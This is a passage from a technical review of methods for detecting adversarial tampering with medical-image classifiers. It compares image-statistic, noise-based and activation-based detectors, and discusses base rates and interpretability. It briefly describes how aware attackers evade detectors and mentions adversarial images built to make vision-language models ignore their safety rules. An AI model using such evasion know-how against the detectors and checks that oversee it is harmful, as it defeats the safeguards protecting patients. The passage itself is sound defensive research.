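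| Colon polyps | 53 endoscopists | 66% | 80% |

Readers do worse still when nobody tells them to look for fakes. In the study RSNA describes, 17 radiologists rated the technical quality of X-rays, some generated by ChatGPT, and only 41% mentioned that some images seemed to be AI-generated. Once they knew, they told real from generated images with an average accuracy of 75%. Visible signs of generation included bones that were too smooth and lungs that were too symmetrical.

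These studies can't show how often radiologists would notice a pixel perturbation. But the results for the two kinds of chest X-ray in Wang and colleagues' study suggest that a fake is harder to spot when it keeps more of a real image, and an image with perturbed pixels keeps nearly all of the original.

### Measuring the image instead

Software can measure patterns too faint to see. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, a June 2026 study, compared radiomic features before and after an attack to test which measurements change. It used scans of a phantom, a plastic block with cylinders of slightly different density inside, rather than scans of patients. A deep network rated how confidently an observer would see a cylinder in each scan and marked its position. The researchers attacked the network with FGSM (ε = 0.001) and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

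Most of the 93 features barely changed. Overall brightness statistics stayed nearly the same, as expected when a perturbation raises some pixels and lowers others. The largest change was in a texture feature called cluster shade, which rose by about 35% in successful FGSM attacks on the confidence rating and by about 20% in successful Carlini–Wagner attacks. Cluster shade hardly changed when the attack targeted the position, but at least one feature that measures patches of uniform brightness fell by about 17% when FGSM was used for this.

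Cluster shade comes from the grey-level co-occurrence matrix:

cluster shade = Σ_i Σ_j (i + j − μ_i − μ_j)³ · p(i, j)

Here p(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs with brightnesses i and j, and μ_i and μ_j are the average brightnesses of the first and second pixels in a pair. Cubing keeps the sign, so pairs brighter than average offset pairs darker than average. In a fairly uniform phantom they may nearly cancel, leaving a total close to zero, so a small absolute change can be a large percentage change.

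The researchers did not build a detector, and a 35% shift alone would not be enough to make one work. They measured each shift against the original scan, which a hospital would not have. Without that reference, a detector would have to recognise an unusually high cluster shade, which it could do only if the shift stood out from the normal differences between scans. Those differences are probably much larger among patients than among scans of one plastic block.

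The study also describes the perturbations as imperceptible up to an ε of about 0.05, without testing this on readers. In the survey with bird photographs, most people noticed perturbations smaller than that. The noise in CT scans may hide perturbations better, but the claim is doubtful near 0.05. It is quite plausible at 0.001, the strength used for the feature comparison.

### A detector with 51 features

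Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, did build a detector from image measurements. It computes 51 features from the image alone:

- Nine describe how the image's energy is spread over coarse, medium and fine patterns, according to a Fourier transform.
- Thirty-nine describe edges: a histogram of their directions in 36 bins, plus the mean, spread and entropy of their strengths.
- Two measure the density of edges and the average response to a set of texture filters.
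- One measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images.

A standard learning method then labels the image as clean or adversarial. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a small neural network and XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees. They used everyday photographs, with 3,000 clean and 3,000 adversarial images for each of four attacks: FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial photographs.

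The detector's accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% on attacks it had trained on, and between 86.17% and 99.6% on others. The features that contributed most were the share of energy in medium-sized patterns, the entropy of the Fourier spectrum and one of the edge directions. Another detector, which reads the attacked network's activations, did almost as well on attacks it had trained on but averaged only about 85% on others.

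The lowest accuracy, 86.17%, came from the small neural network when it was trained on Carlini–Wagner attacks and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUC in the same test was 99.19%, so it still ranked nearly all the adversarial images above the clean ones, but the threshold it had learned from Carlini–Wagner attacks was wrong for DAmageNet. A hospital has to set its threshold before it knows which attack it will face, so accuracy is the more realistic measure here.

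Yang and colleagues also argue mathematically that the features separate clean images from adversarial ones, but they show only that a straight boundary can separate an image from its altered copy if the perturbation moves it far enough in the feature space. A straight boundary can separate any two different points. A detector has to separate all clean images from all altered ones with a single boundary, and only experiments can show whether that is possible.

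The main gap in those experiments is that none used medical images. Small perturbations could also be harder to detect. In a test with adversarial images designed to make vision-language models ignore their safety rules, the detector's accuracy was 98.2% when the attack had no limit on pixel changes, but 86.8% when changes were limited to 16/255, the smallest limit in that test. The attacks on clinical classifiers succeeded with changes of 1/255 or less. The detectors in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* were also less accurate against smaller perturbations on cancer scans.

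FeatureLens uses only the image, so a deep network's opacity does not help an attacker evade it. An attacker who knew the 51 features could try to keep them within their normal ranges, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### Adding noise and watching the prediction

A classifier's confidence is a poor sign of tampering because it can stay high under attack. Tests based on the classifier's output therefore change the image slightly and measure how much the prediction changes.

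Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a test for classifiers with two possible answers. Let p(x) be the probability of disease that the classifier gives for image x. The test adds random noise η to the image and calculates how far the prediction moves:

t = p(x + η) − p(x)

The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.03, or about eight brightness levels. The test repeats this eight times and takes the median. On clean images, t is usually small and can have either sign. The spread of these movements sets the threshold:

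θ = 2 · (standard deviation of t on clean images)

The test flags the image if adding noise moves the prediction towards the other diagnosis by more than θ. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska reason that the noise is small compared with the image but large compared with the perturbation, so it should disrupt the attack and let the prediction return to the correct diagnosis.

The test depends on the classifier being non-linear, so it might fail on a feature-based classifier whose score is close to a weighted sum of the pixels. In the earlier linear example, the attacker shifts the score by 5.9. Random noise of this size would typically shift it by about 0.12, whether or not someone had attacked the image, and the attacker's 5.9 would remain. The study included only deep networks.

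On those, it worked well. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska used children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, and three networks pretrained on everyday photographs. They attacked each one using FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method and DeepFool. Averaged over the four attacks, the test flagged these shares of attacked and clean images:

| Network | Chest X-rays: attacked, clean | Brain MRI: attacked, clean | Retinal photographs: attacked, clean |
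|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1%, 2.5% | 97.9%, 2.2% | 93.0%, 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3%, 3.7% | 98.1%, 1.8% | 93.7%, 4.4% |
| ViT-B16, a vision transformer | 92.2%, 4.0% | 94.1%, 2.2% | 89.0%, 2.3% |

Overall, the test detected 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. Its weakest result was detecting 81.7% of FGSM attacks on retinal photographs with ResNet50V2. It needs no training of its own and only a few extra runs of the classifier. On every network, it also outperformed a detector based on activations.

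These averages leave out images that the network had misclassified before the attack and attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, since missing them does no harm. When Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska included every image for one chest X-ray classifier, the share of attacked images the test caught fell to 86.1%, and the false-positive rate was 3.0%.

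A more serious problem is that the attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped. Many of the altered images were therefore probably only just across the boundary between the two diagnoses, where a little noise can push them back. PGD normally runs for a fixed number of steps and can keep increasing the network's confidence in the wrong answer. An image altered that way might withstand the noise much better.

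The perturbations were also small, with an ε between 0.001 and 0.01 for the three attacks other than DeepFool, so the noise was at least three times as strong. Finlayson and colleagues used an ε of 0.02, and disrupting a perturbation that large would probably take more noise, which would also change the predictions for clean images more. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tried noise levels from 0.01 to 0.05 and found 0.03 the best overall, though the best level ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 depending on the classifier and image type. They seem to have chosen 0.03 using the same images on which they reported their results, which would make the results slightly too favourable.

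### Can an attacker adapt to the noise test?

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody can design an attack to evade the test. They argue that noise destroys information, so a perturbation that survives the noise would be hard to make. But they did not try to make one or prove that it is impossible. All four attacks in the study are standard methods that were not designed to evade the test.

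By the study's own account, the test would be weaker against adversarial patches, which a little noise hardly affects. The study discounts them because a patch on a radiological image is easy to see. That is probably true if someone looks at the image, but patches still show that an attack can withstand noise. It is unknown how faint such an attack could be.

So far, the 94.8% figure applies only to attackers who do not know that the hospital uses the test. Only an experiment with attackers who do know could show whether the figure holds for them too.

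### How many alarms would be real?

Even if the 94.8% held against every attacker, rare tampering would still mean mostly false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is:

share correct = r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·f)

Here r is the share of images that someone has tampered with, s is the share of those that the test catches, and f is the share of clean images that it wrongly flags. Nobody knows r for a real hospital. Suppose it is one in 10,000. Among 10,000 images, the test would then raise about 300 false alarms (3.0% of 9,999) and have a 94.8% chance of catching the one tampered image. About one in 317 of its alarms (0.3%) would be correct.

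A flagged image would still be about 30 times more likely than an average image to have been tampered with, but staff who had checked 300 clean images in a row might well stop taking alarms seriously. Even if the test caught every tampered image, only about 0.3% of alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one clean image in 10,500. At the present false-positive rate, reaching that share would require tampering in about one image in 33.

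Radiologists would do worse screening images by eye. In the study by Wang and colleagues, radiologists wrongly called 7.6% of real X-rays synthetic and missed more than half of the synthetic ones.

A second test could reduce the false alarms. If a hospital acted only when both tests flagged an image, and each had the error rates of the noise test, it would get about nine false alarms in 10,000 images and catch about 90% of attacks, assuming the tests make their mistakes independently. A test on image statistics and a test on the output might be nearly independent, but an unusual scan could set off both.

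The burden of a false alarm depends on what the hospital does next. If a radiologist reads the flagged image without the classifier's answer, 300 alarms add 300 readings, some of which would be useful anyway. In the chest X-ray test that included every image, 1.8% of the clean images for which the classifier's prediction was close to the correct diagnosis set off an alarm. If the threshold was the same throughout, the rate among the remaining clean images was about 5.4%. False alarms would therefore be more common among images that were difficult for the classifier or that it got wrong.

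## Can tampering be detected from the network's internal activations?

A hospital that runs its own classifier can also record the intermediate values the network computes. In the medical study by Ma and colleagues, the second-to-last layer of each ResNet-50 had 128 units, so the network turned every image into a list of 128 numbers. A detector needs only a consistent difference between the lists from tampered and clean images.

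Each list of activations is a point in a 128-dimensional space, where images that the network treats alike lie close together. To change the diagnosis, an attack has to move the image's point from one region to another. Most detectors check whether the point ends up where unaltered images with the new diagnosis lie.

### How the detectors measure abnormality

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, expected an attacked image to move towards the region of the wrong class without quite reaching it. They therefore measured how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the new image. This is the kernel density:

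density(x) = (1/n) · Σ_i exp(−‖a(x) − a(x_i)‖² / σ²)

Here a(x) is the list of late-layer activations for image x, the x_i are the n training images of the class that the network assigned to x, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution shrinks with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 0.5 adds exp(−0.25), or 0.78, to the sum, and one at distance 2 adds exp(−4), or 0.02. A low density suggests tampering. Ma and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, presumably by mistake, because the most distant images would then count most.

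Feinman and colleagues followed an attack on handwritten digits step by step. The density for the true class fell while the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed around the step where the network's answer changed. They acknowledge that density works poorly when the attacked image lands very close to real images of the wrong class, so they also measured how much the output varied over 50 runs of the network, with randomly chosen units switched off each time. Together, the two measures had AUCs of 85% to 93% on standard tasks.

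Density can also miss differences in how the neighbours are arranged. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, give an example in which a tampered point and a clean one have the same density. (Xingjun Ma is the first author of both this study and the medical one.) Their alternative, local intrinsic dimensionality, measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 2², and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2³. In a space of m dimensions the factor is 2^m, so when m is large, nearly all the neighbours lie close to the outer edge. The estimate uses the distances r_1 to r_k from the image to its k nearest neighbours, in order:

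LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ_i ln(r_i / r_k) ]

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a clean image lie at distances 1, 2 and 4. The logarithms of 1/4, 2/4 and 4/4 are −1.386, −0.693 and 0. Their average is −0.693, so the estimate is 1/0.693, or about 1.4. For a tampered image with neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0, the logarithms are −0.105, −0.051 and 0. Their average is −0.052, so the estimate is about 19. The furthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases, but the tampered image has no neighbour that is much closer than the rest. Three neighbours are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the 2018 study used 20 or 30, drawn from batches of 100 clean images.

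Tampered images should have higher values because a perturbation can change every pixel separately, whereas real images vary in far fewer ways. The perturbation tends to push an image slightly outside the region of real images, where its neighbours come from several classes.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced straight-line distance with Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each activation normally varies:

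d(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (a(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a(x) − μ_c)

μ_c is the average list of activations for the training images of class c. C is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary around their class averages and how far they vary together. Take two unrelated activations, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 0.1. An image that is 5 units from average on the first adds (5/10)², or 0.25, to the distance. An image only 0.5 units from average on the second adds (0.5/0.1)², or 25. A small change therefore counts heavily if real images hardly ever show it.

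Lee and colleagues calculated this distance at several layers and combined the results in a weighted sum. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images, their detector caught 95.8% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, compared with 82.9% for local intrinsic dimensionality.

The most direct method is to train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, on the raw activations of clean and attacked images instead of on these measures. The classifier can pick up differences that nobody thought to measure, but also differences unrelated to attacks. The other methods can also have this problem, because researchers usually train a small classifier on known attacks to combine the measurements or set a threshold.

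### Near-perfect scores on medical images

In their medical study, Ma and colleagues tried three of these methods on the retinal, chest X-ray and skin classifiers that they had attacked. They also tried a version of the direct method that first rounds the activations to coarse levels. They attacked images that the network had classified correctly, trained the detectors on about four-fifths of the images and tested them on the rest. The AUCs were:

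| Detector | Retinal: FGSM | Retinal: multi-step attacks | X-ray: FGSM | X-ray: multi-step attacks | Skin: FGSM | Skin: multi-step attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Raw activations | 99.97% | 99.99–100% | 99.97% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.5–99.8% |
| Rounded activations | 98.9% | 99.8–99.95% | 87.6% | 92.1–99.2% | 86.5% | 89.3–95.5% |
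| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 94.2% | 99.2–99.6% | 78.4% | 95.2–96.9% | 64.8% | 92.7–95.9% |

The multi-step attacks were the basic iterative method, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Detectors using kernel density scored above 99% throughout, and those using raw activations scored above 98%. These results are the source of the claim that simple detectors catch attacks on medical networks.

Local intrinsic dimensionality did much worse, especially against FGSM. This reverses the result from 2018, when it beat kernel density against every attack on digits and everyday photographs. A shortage of training images may be part of the reason. The detector takes one measurement per layer, and a ResNet-50 has many layers, so its classifier must learn to combine many measurements. The detector did best on retinal photographs (8,515 training images), worse on X-rays (6,706) and worst on skin photographs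 (426). Three collections are too few to confirm this explanation, and they also differ in other ways.

Ma and colleagues explain the high scores by how an attack shifts the network's attention. They used Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that contributed most to the answer. In their example of a cat, the attack moved the network's attention from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In the medical examples, it moved from the lesion to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. They also found that clean medical images activate only a small part of the network's late layers, whereas everyday photographs activate a large part, so even a slight distortion would stand out in a medical image.

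The explanation is plausible, but it is based on a few example images. The study does not test it directly by checking whether attacks that move the attention further are also easier to detect.

### Were the tests too easy?

Ma and colleagues report that similar detectors often have AUCs below 80% on everyday photographs, and conclude that medical attacks are much easier to detect. The 2018 figures suggest that part of the gap comes from how long the attack runs. On CIFAR-10, kernel density had an AUC of 68.4% against a version of the basic iterative method that stopped as soon as the network's answer changed, and 98.7% against a version that always ran for 50 steps. The medical study set the method to 40 steps and mentions no early stop, so its 100% is more comparable to the 98.7%.

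The gap for FGSM, a single-step attack, is harder to explain. Kernel density scored only 64.9% against it on CIFAR-10, compared with at least 99.3% on the medical images. But the earlier study's task was also harder, because the untampered group included images with random noise as strong as the adversarial perturbations, so that a detector could not succeed by flagging anything noisy. The medical study mentions only clean and attacked images, so its scores don't show whether these detectors would also flag images with harmless noise.

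The X-ray scores in particular may be inflated, because X-rays with no finding far outnumbered those with pneumothorax. Most of the images that the classifier got right were therefore probably labelled "no finding", and a successful attack would have changed that label to "pneumothorax". A detector could do well by flagging every image that the classifier labelled "pneumothorax". If 95% of the correctly classified X-rays had no finding, this rule would catch 95% of the successful attacks and wrongly flag 5% of the clean images. The late activations largely determine the classifier's label, so a detector trained on them could easily learn this rule.

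Ma and colleagues also tested whether detectors trained on one attack, either FGSM or PGD, recognise the other attacks, and reported an AUC of 100% in every case. However, they used the same images for training and testing. Each detector had already seen every clean test image, labelled as clean, and a version of it altered by a different attack, so it may have memorised some of the answers.

One comparison makes this more than a theoretical worry. On skin photographs it had not seen, the raw-activation detector trained on FGSM had an AUC of 98.7% against FGSM. In the transfer test, a detector trained on PGD scored 100% against FGSM. A detector would not normally recognise an unfamiliar attack better than the one it trained on. (The text says that this test used the rounded activations and the table says raw ones, but the rounded ones had scored only 86.5%, which makes the jump even stranger.)

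### Detecting a change in the explanation

In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed tested transfer with a detector that uses SHAP values instead of activations. They trained DenseNet-121 to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, with 82% accuracy, and attacked it with PGD and Carlini–Wagner. The SHAP values measure how much each pixel contributed to the network's answer.

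A pixel's SHAP value is the average change in the prediction when that pixel is added to each possible combination of other pixels. An X-ray has too many combinations to try, so Watson and Al Moubayed used an approximation based on the network's gradients. On an example X-ray, the important pixels formed clusters in the chest before the attack and were scattered across the image afterwards. This resembles the shift in attention that Ma and colleagues described.

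Two of their detectors, a small neural network and a convolutional network, learned from the SHAP values of both genuine and attacked X-rays. Two others used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. They trained the autoencoders on genuine X-rays only, expecting them to rebuild the SHAP values of attacked ones badly, and used a support vector machine to decide how large an error was suspicious. For comparison, they also tested kernel density. The share of X-rays that each detector labelled correctly was:

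| Detector | Trained and tested on PGD | Trained and tested on Carlini–Wagner | Trained on PGD, tested on Carlini–Wagner | Trained on Carlini–Wagner, tested on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, small neural network | 99% | 100% | 58% | 46% |
| SHAP, convolutional network | 100% | 100% | 55% | 65% |
| SHAP, plain autoencoder | 79% | 79% | 77% | 79% |
| SHAP, variational autoencoder | 88% | 85% | 86% | 88% |
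| Kernel density | 83% | 84% | 72% | 66% |

The detectors trained directly on attacked X-rays were almost perfect against the attack they were trained on but little better than guessing against the other, so they seem to have learned features specific to one attack method. The variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to the compression, was less accurate against a known attack but lost almost no accuracy when the attack changed. A hospital can't know which method an attacker will use, so a detector that stays between 85% and 88% is more useful to it than one that can fall from 100% to 55%.

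Patients with an enlarged heart accounted for 29% of the X-rays but 40% of the autoencoder methods' errors. A detector with this bias would fail more often on the patients who most need a correct diagnosis.

Kernel density did much worse in Watson and Al Moubayed's study than in the study by Ma and colleagues. Ma and colleagues' AUC of above 99% would normally allow an accuracy of about 95%, but Watson and Al Moubayed measured only 83% to 84%. The two studies used different networks, diseases and X-ray collections, and Watson and Al Moubayed's version of PGD stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image. Attacks that stop early were also harder for kernel density to detect on CIFAR-10. The near-perfect scores may therefore depend on attacks that continue after the network is already wrong.

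### Five detectors on cancer scans

The detectors in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (2023) do not use the attacked network's activations, although the paper often appears alongside these studies. The attacked classifiers were VGG16 networks that detected cancer in lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. Two of the detectors were separate networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. The other three applied a standard learning method to deep features from a DenseNet-121.

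Marina Joel, Arman Avesta and their colleagues trained every detector on the basic iterative method and tested it on that attack, FGSM and PGD. Against PGD with an ε of 0.004, about one brightness level, *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* reports these accuracies for three of the detectors:

| Detector | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
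| DenseNet-121 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Random forest on deep features | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

The random forest had worked almost perfectly for Ma and colleagues, but in their study it used features from the network under attack. An attack that distorts VGG16's activations does not necessarily distort a DenseNet-121's in the same way. This may explain the random forest's poor results, though the two studies also used different images. The whole-network detectors did very well on CT and mammograms, which suggests that the images themselves contained a clear trace of the attack.

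Training the detectors on smaller perturbations helped them catch weak attacks, but only until the differences became too slight to learn. Joel and colleagues consider missing such attacks tolerable because they do less damage. Their MRI results are a counterexample, because the DenseNet-121 detector got about one image in five wrong even though the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 92.4% to 7.7%.

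They also measured how much a detector helps with diagnosis. They mixed clean images with attacked ones, removed everything that the ResNet-50 detector flagged, and let the classifier diagnose the rest. Wrongly removed clean images counted as errors. For comparison, they tested adversarial training, alone and combined with the detector:

| Defence | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
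| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

On CT scans and mammograms, the detector brought accuracy back to about its level on clean images, 75.4% and 76.4%. On MRI, accuracy remained 18 points short, and adversarial training worked much better than the detector. Adding the detector to adversarial training raised accuracy on two kinds of scan but lowered it on MRI, probably because the detector also removed clean images that the classifier would have diagnosed correctly.

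### Mahalanobis distance on medical images and in recent tests

*Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared Mahalanobis distance, which Ma and colleagues had not tried on medical images, with local intrinsic dimensionality on images used to diagnose malaria. In one set of four tests, Mahalanobis distance had an accuracy of at least 97.5% in three and 62.0% in the hardest. Local intrinsic dimensionality was less accurate in all four, with 46.1% in the hardest.

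A detector's accuracy can depend on which layer's activations it uses. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, used Mahalanobis distance to detect unusual chest X-rays rather than attacks. In one example, the X-rays showed pacemakers and the network had been trained only on X-rays without them. The best layer depended on the kind of abnormality, and no single layer or combination of layers was best for all of them. If the same is true of attacks, a hospital that chooses layers using known attacks may choose the wrong layers for detecting new ones.

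Mahalanobis distance was also the activation-based method that performed worse than Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's noise test in October 2026. It raised more false alarms too, though they give no figures for it. They used three layers of the two convolutional networks but only one layer of the vision transformer, because using more would have taken too much computing. Their attacks stopped early, which may also have made the activations look less abnormal. The noise test's 94.8% is among the best recent results on medical images.

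A high detection score can be misleading, as a test outside medicine shows. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes attacks on programs that recognise AI-generated images. The researchers built a detector that combined Mahalanobis distances from five depths of a large network, using 100 images of each kind. Its AUC was 100% in cross-validation, where the detector repeatedly trains on part of a collection and labels the rest. On a separate test set, it caught none of the attacked images. It also missed all 1,002 adversarial images that the researchers had made themselves. They then switched to a method that does not depend on the scale of the distances, so a shift in that scale probably caused the failures.

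Ordinary JPEG compression also misled the detector. When the researchers used a single Mahalanobis distance to separate attacked images from heavily compressed ones, the AUC was 2.2%, meaning that the detector nearly always ranked compressed images as more suspicious than attacked ones. Hospitals also compress, resize and convert images, and a detector trained on images straight from a public collection may react to those changes. Mu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* that research on detection has largely overlooked the effect of such processing, and that detection accuracy varies greatly with the type and strength of the attack.

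Better statistics might solve part of the problem. The method of Lee and colleagues assumes that activations vary in the same way in every class, and a few odd training images can distort its estimate of that variation. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the variation separately for each class and leaves out the images, or the single activations, that fit worst. Separate estimates could suit medicine, where diseased scans probably vary more than healthy ones. However, the paper's tests on adversarial examples used everyday images, and a better estimate of normal activations would not help if the hospital's images had changed since the detector was trained.

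### When the attacker knows about the detector

The main objection to all these scores is that published medical defences, including detectors, have failed against attackers who knew about them. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2024) evaded all five of the advanced defences they tested.

The AUCs above 98% therefore apply to standard attacks, which aim only to fool the classifier. An aware attacker can also use a standard attack, so a detector can do no better against the best aware attack than against standard ones, and it may do far worse. Levy and colleagues describe their study as qualitative, so it gives no corrected AUC.

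The detection scores are still evidence against the argument that opacity makes tampering harder to detect. A hospital would have a fair chance of noticing a published attack if the attacker knew nothing about the detector and the hospital's images resembled those in the detector's training data.

Designers of detectors have sometimes tested them against attackers who knew about them and reported success. In 2018, Ma and colleagues tried an attack that took local intrinsic dimensionality into account. It failed at least 95.7% of the time on images of digits and everyday photographs. But they wrote that they had used the attacks' default settings and had not looked for the strongest version, so the result is weak evidence that a more determined attacker would fail too.

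## Why might internal inspection be harder in a deep network than in a feature-based classifier?

High detection scores count against the argument that attacks are harder to find inside deep networks because the networks are opaque, but they don't show where the argument goes wrong. The argument is roughly that people can understand the measurements inside a feature-based classifier, but not the activations inside a deep network. A network also computes far more numbers, and no single one accounts for the diagnosis. Finally, a change to the image that is too small to see grows as it passes through the layers, so there is no obvious point at which the diagnosis went wrong. An auditor who examines a classifier's inner numbers for signs of an attack should therefore have a harder time with a deep network.

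### Values with and without a meaning

A radiomic feature is defined before anyone builds the classifier. The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative publishes names and formulas for these features, and instructions for preparing the scan. An auditor can recompute a tumour's volume from the formula, and a radiologist can check it against the scan.

An activation in a deep network has no predefined meaning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, write that language model activations, as lists of raw numbers, are "opaque to a human reader", and the same is true of an image classifier's activations. If a team trains the same network twice, starting from different random parameters, unit 57 of a given layer will usually respond to different patterns each time. Doctors may not look for any of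 those patterns. Rundo and Militello cite a breast imaging study by Makino and colleagues in which deep networks judged soft tissue partly by fine-grained patterns that radiologists ignore.

Recomputing a feature would expose faulty software or altered stored measurements, but it is less useful against an adversarial attack. The perturbation is in the pixels, so an auditor would start from the tampered image and get the same misleading value. Recomputing a deep network's activations has the same limitation.

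The main advantage of a defined feature is that a person can compare it with the scan, but this works only for features that people can judge by eye. A radiologist who sees a tumour 3 cm across knows that a measured diameter of 1 cm is wrong, but nobody can look at a tumour and say whether the entropy of its co-occurrence matrix should be 5.1 or 5.6. Normal values also shift for harmless reasons. Rundo and Militello list the scan's resolution, the number of brightness bins and the choice of software, so an unusual value may only reflect a different scanner.

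An auditor who knows what each of a classifier's 300 texture features means may still have little idea why it gave its answer. A kernel support vector machine, for example, compares a new case with many stored cases, using all the features at once. The effect of raising one feature, such as contrast, depends on which stored cases are closest, so the same rise can push one patient's result towards "malignant" and another's towards "benign".

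Checking features one at a time could also miss an attack. Suppose a linear classifier uses 300 features, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across patients, with weights of +0.05 or −0.05. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.2 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 300 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 3, enough to take it from 1.5 to −1.5. Each feature has moved by only a fifth of a standard deviation, too little for anyone to notice. Whether pixel changes could produce this coordinated shift depends on the features.

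To catch this attack, the auditor would have to check whether the 300 values are plausible together, for instance by calculating their Mahalanobis distance from those of clean images. Researchers use the same calculation on a deep network's activations. The argument from meaning is therefore strongest for a classifier with perhaps ten familiar measurements and a simple rule, and much weaker for a large radiomic model.

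### Ten million numbers

A ResNet-50 computes roughly ten million intermediate values for one image of 224 by 224 pixels, counting only the outputs of its convolutional layers. A radiomics program might compute a few hundred or a few thousand features for each tumour. The gap is smaller if the program calculates each feature separately at every point of a scan, an option that Rundo and Militello describe, but most classifiers use one value per feature for the whole region.

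No auditor could read ten million values. Many researchers also believe that networks represent a concept through a combination of units, in which case there may be no single value for "collapsed lung" to look up.

A detector needs only a statistical difference, though, not an explanation for it. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) used a statistical test that confidently recognised groups of inputs containing adversarial examples once the groups had between 10 and 100 inputs. The test could not identify which individual inputs were adversarial, so the researchers also trained the classifier to assign adversarial inputs to an extra output class. This classifier either detected more than 80% of adversarial examples or forced the attacker to increase the perturbation by more than 150%.

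Ma and colleagues plotted a network's late activations for clean and attacked medical images using t-SNE, a method that draws long lists of numbers as points on a flat map and places similar lists close together. A straight line could almost separate the two groups. t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but the high detection scores on the same networks suggest that this gap was real.

The number of values in a deep network does cause one problem for detection. Suppose an auditor has 10 clean and 10 tampered images and looks for a value that is higher in every image of one group than in every image of the other. A value unrelated to tampering would pass by chance about once in 92,000 tries. About 108 of ten million such values would pass, but almost certainly none of 300 such features. The auditor of a deep network therefore needs more examples or must decide beforehand which values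 to examine. Ma and colleagues' activation detectors mostly used a single layer of 128 units, which avoids much of the problem.

Internal values that people can interpret are not always the best for detection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used individual units of language models, chosen for what they appeared to represent, to detect harmful text. These units generally outperformed a keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who used only values they could interpret might therefore catch fewer attacks.

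### Growth from layer to layer

Someone searching a deep network for the layer where it went wrong might not find one, because a small change to the image can grow gradually across many layers. If each of 50 layers enlarged a change by 10%, it would be about 117 times as large at the end. Real layers enlarge a change by different amounts, and some shrink it, but small increases can still build up to a large effect. Ma and colleagues looked for this cumulative effect in a late layer of ResNet-50 and found clear distortions, especially in medical images.

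A feature-based classifier has fewer steps than a deep network, so an auditor has fewer places to search. Its first step can still be very sensitive. Local binary patterns, for example, are sensitive to a change of one brightness level.

Growth also helps the detector. A classifier computes its diagnosis from its last set of inner numbers, so an attack has to move those numbers to change the diagnosis. Suppose the final step is linear and the score of the correct diagnosis leads that of the only alternative by m. If w is the difference between the two sets of weights and Δa is the change in the late activations, the diagnosis can flip only if

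w · Δa ≤ −m, which requires ‖Δa‖ ≥ m / ‖w‖

If the lead is 3 and ‖w‖ is 0.5, the activations have to move by at least 6 units, however faint the perturbation is in the image. The same inequality applies to a linear classifier built on hand-designed features, so a successful attack has to move those features by some minimum distance too.

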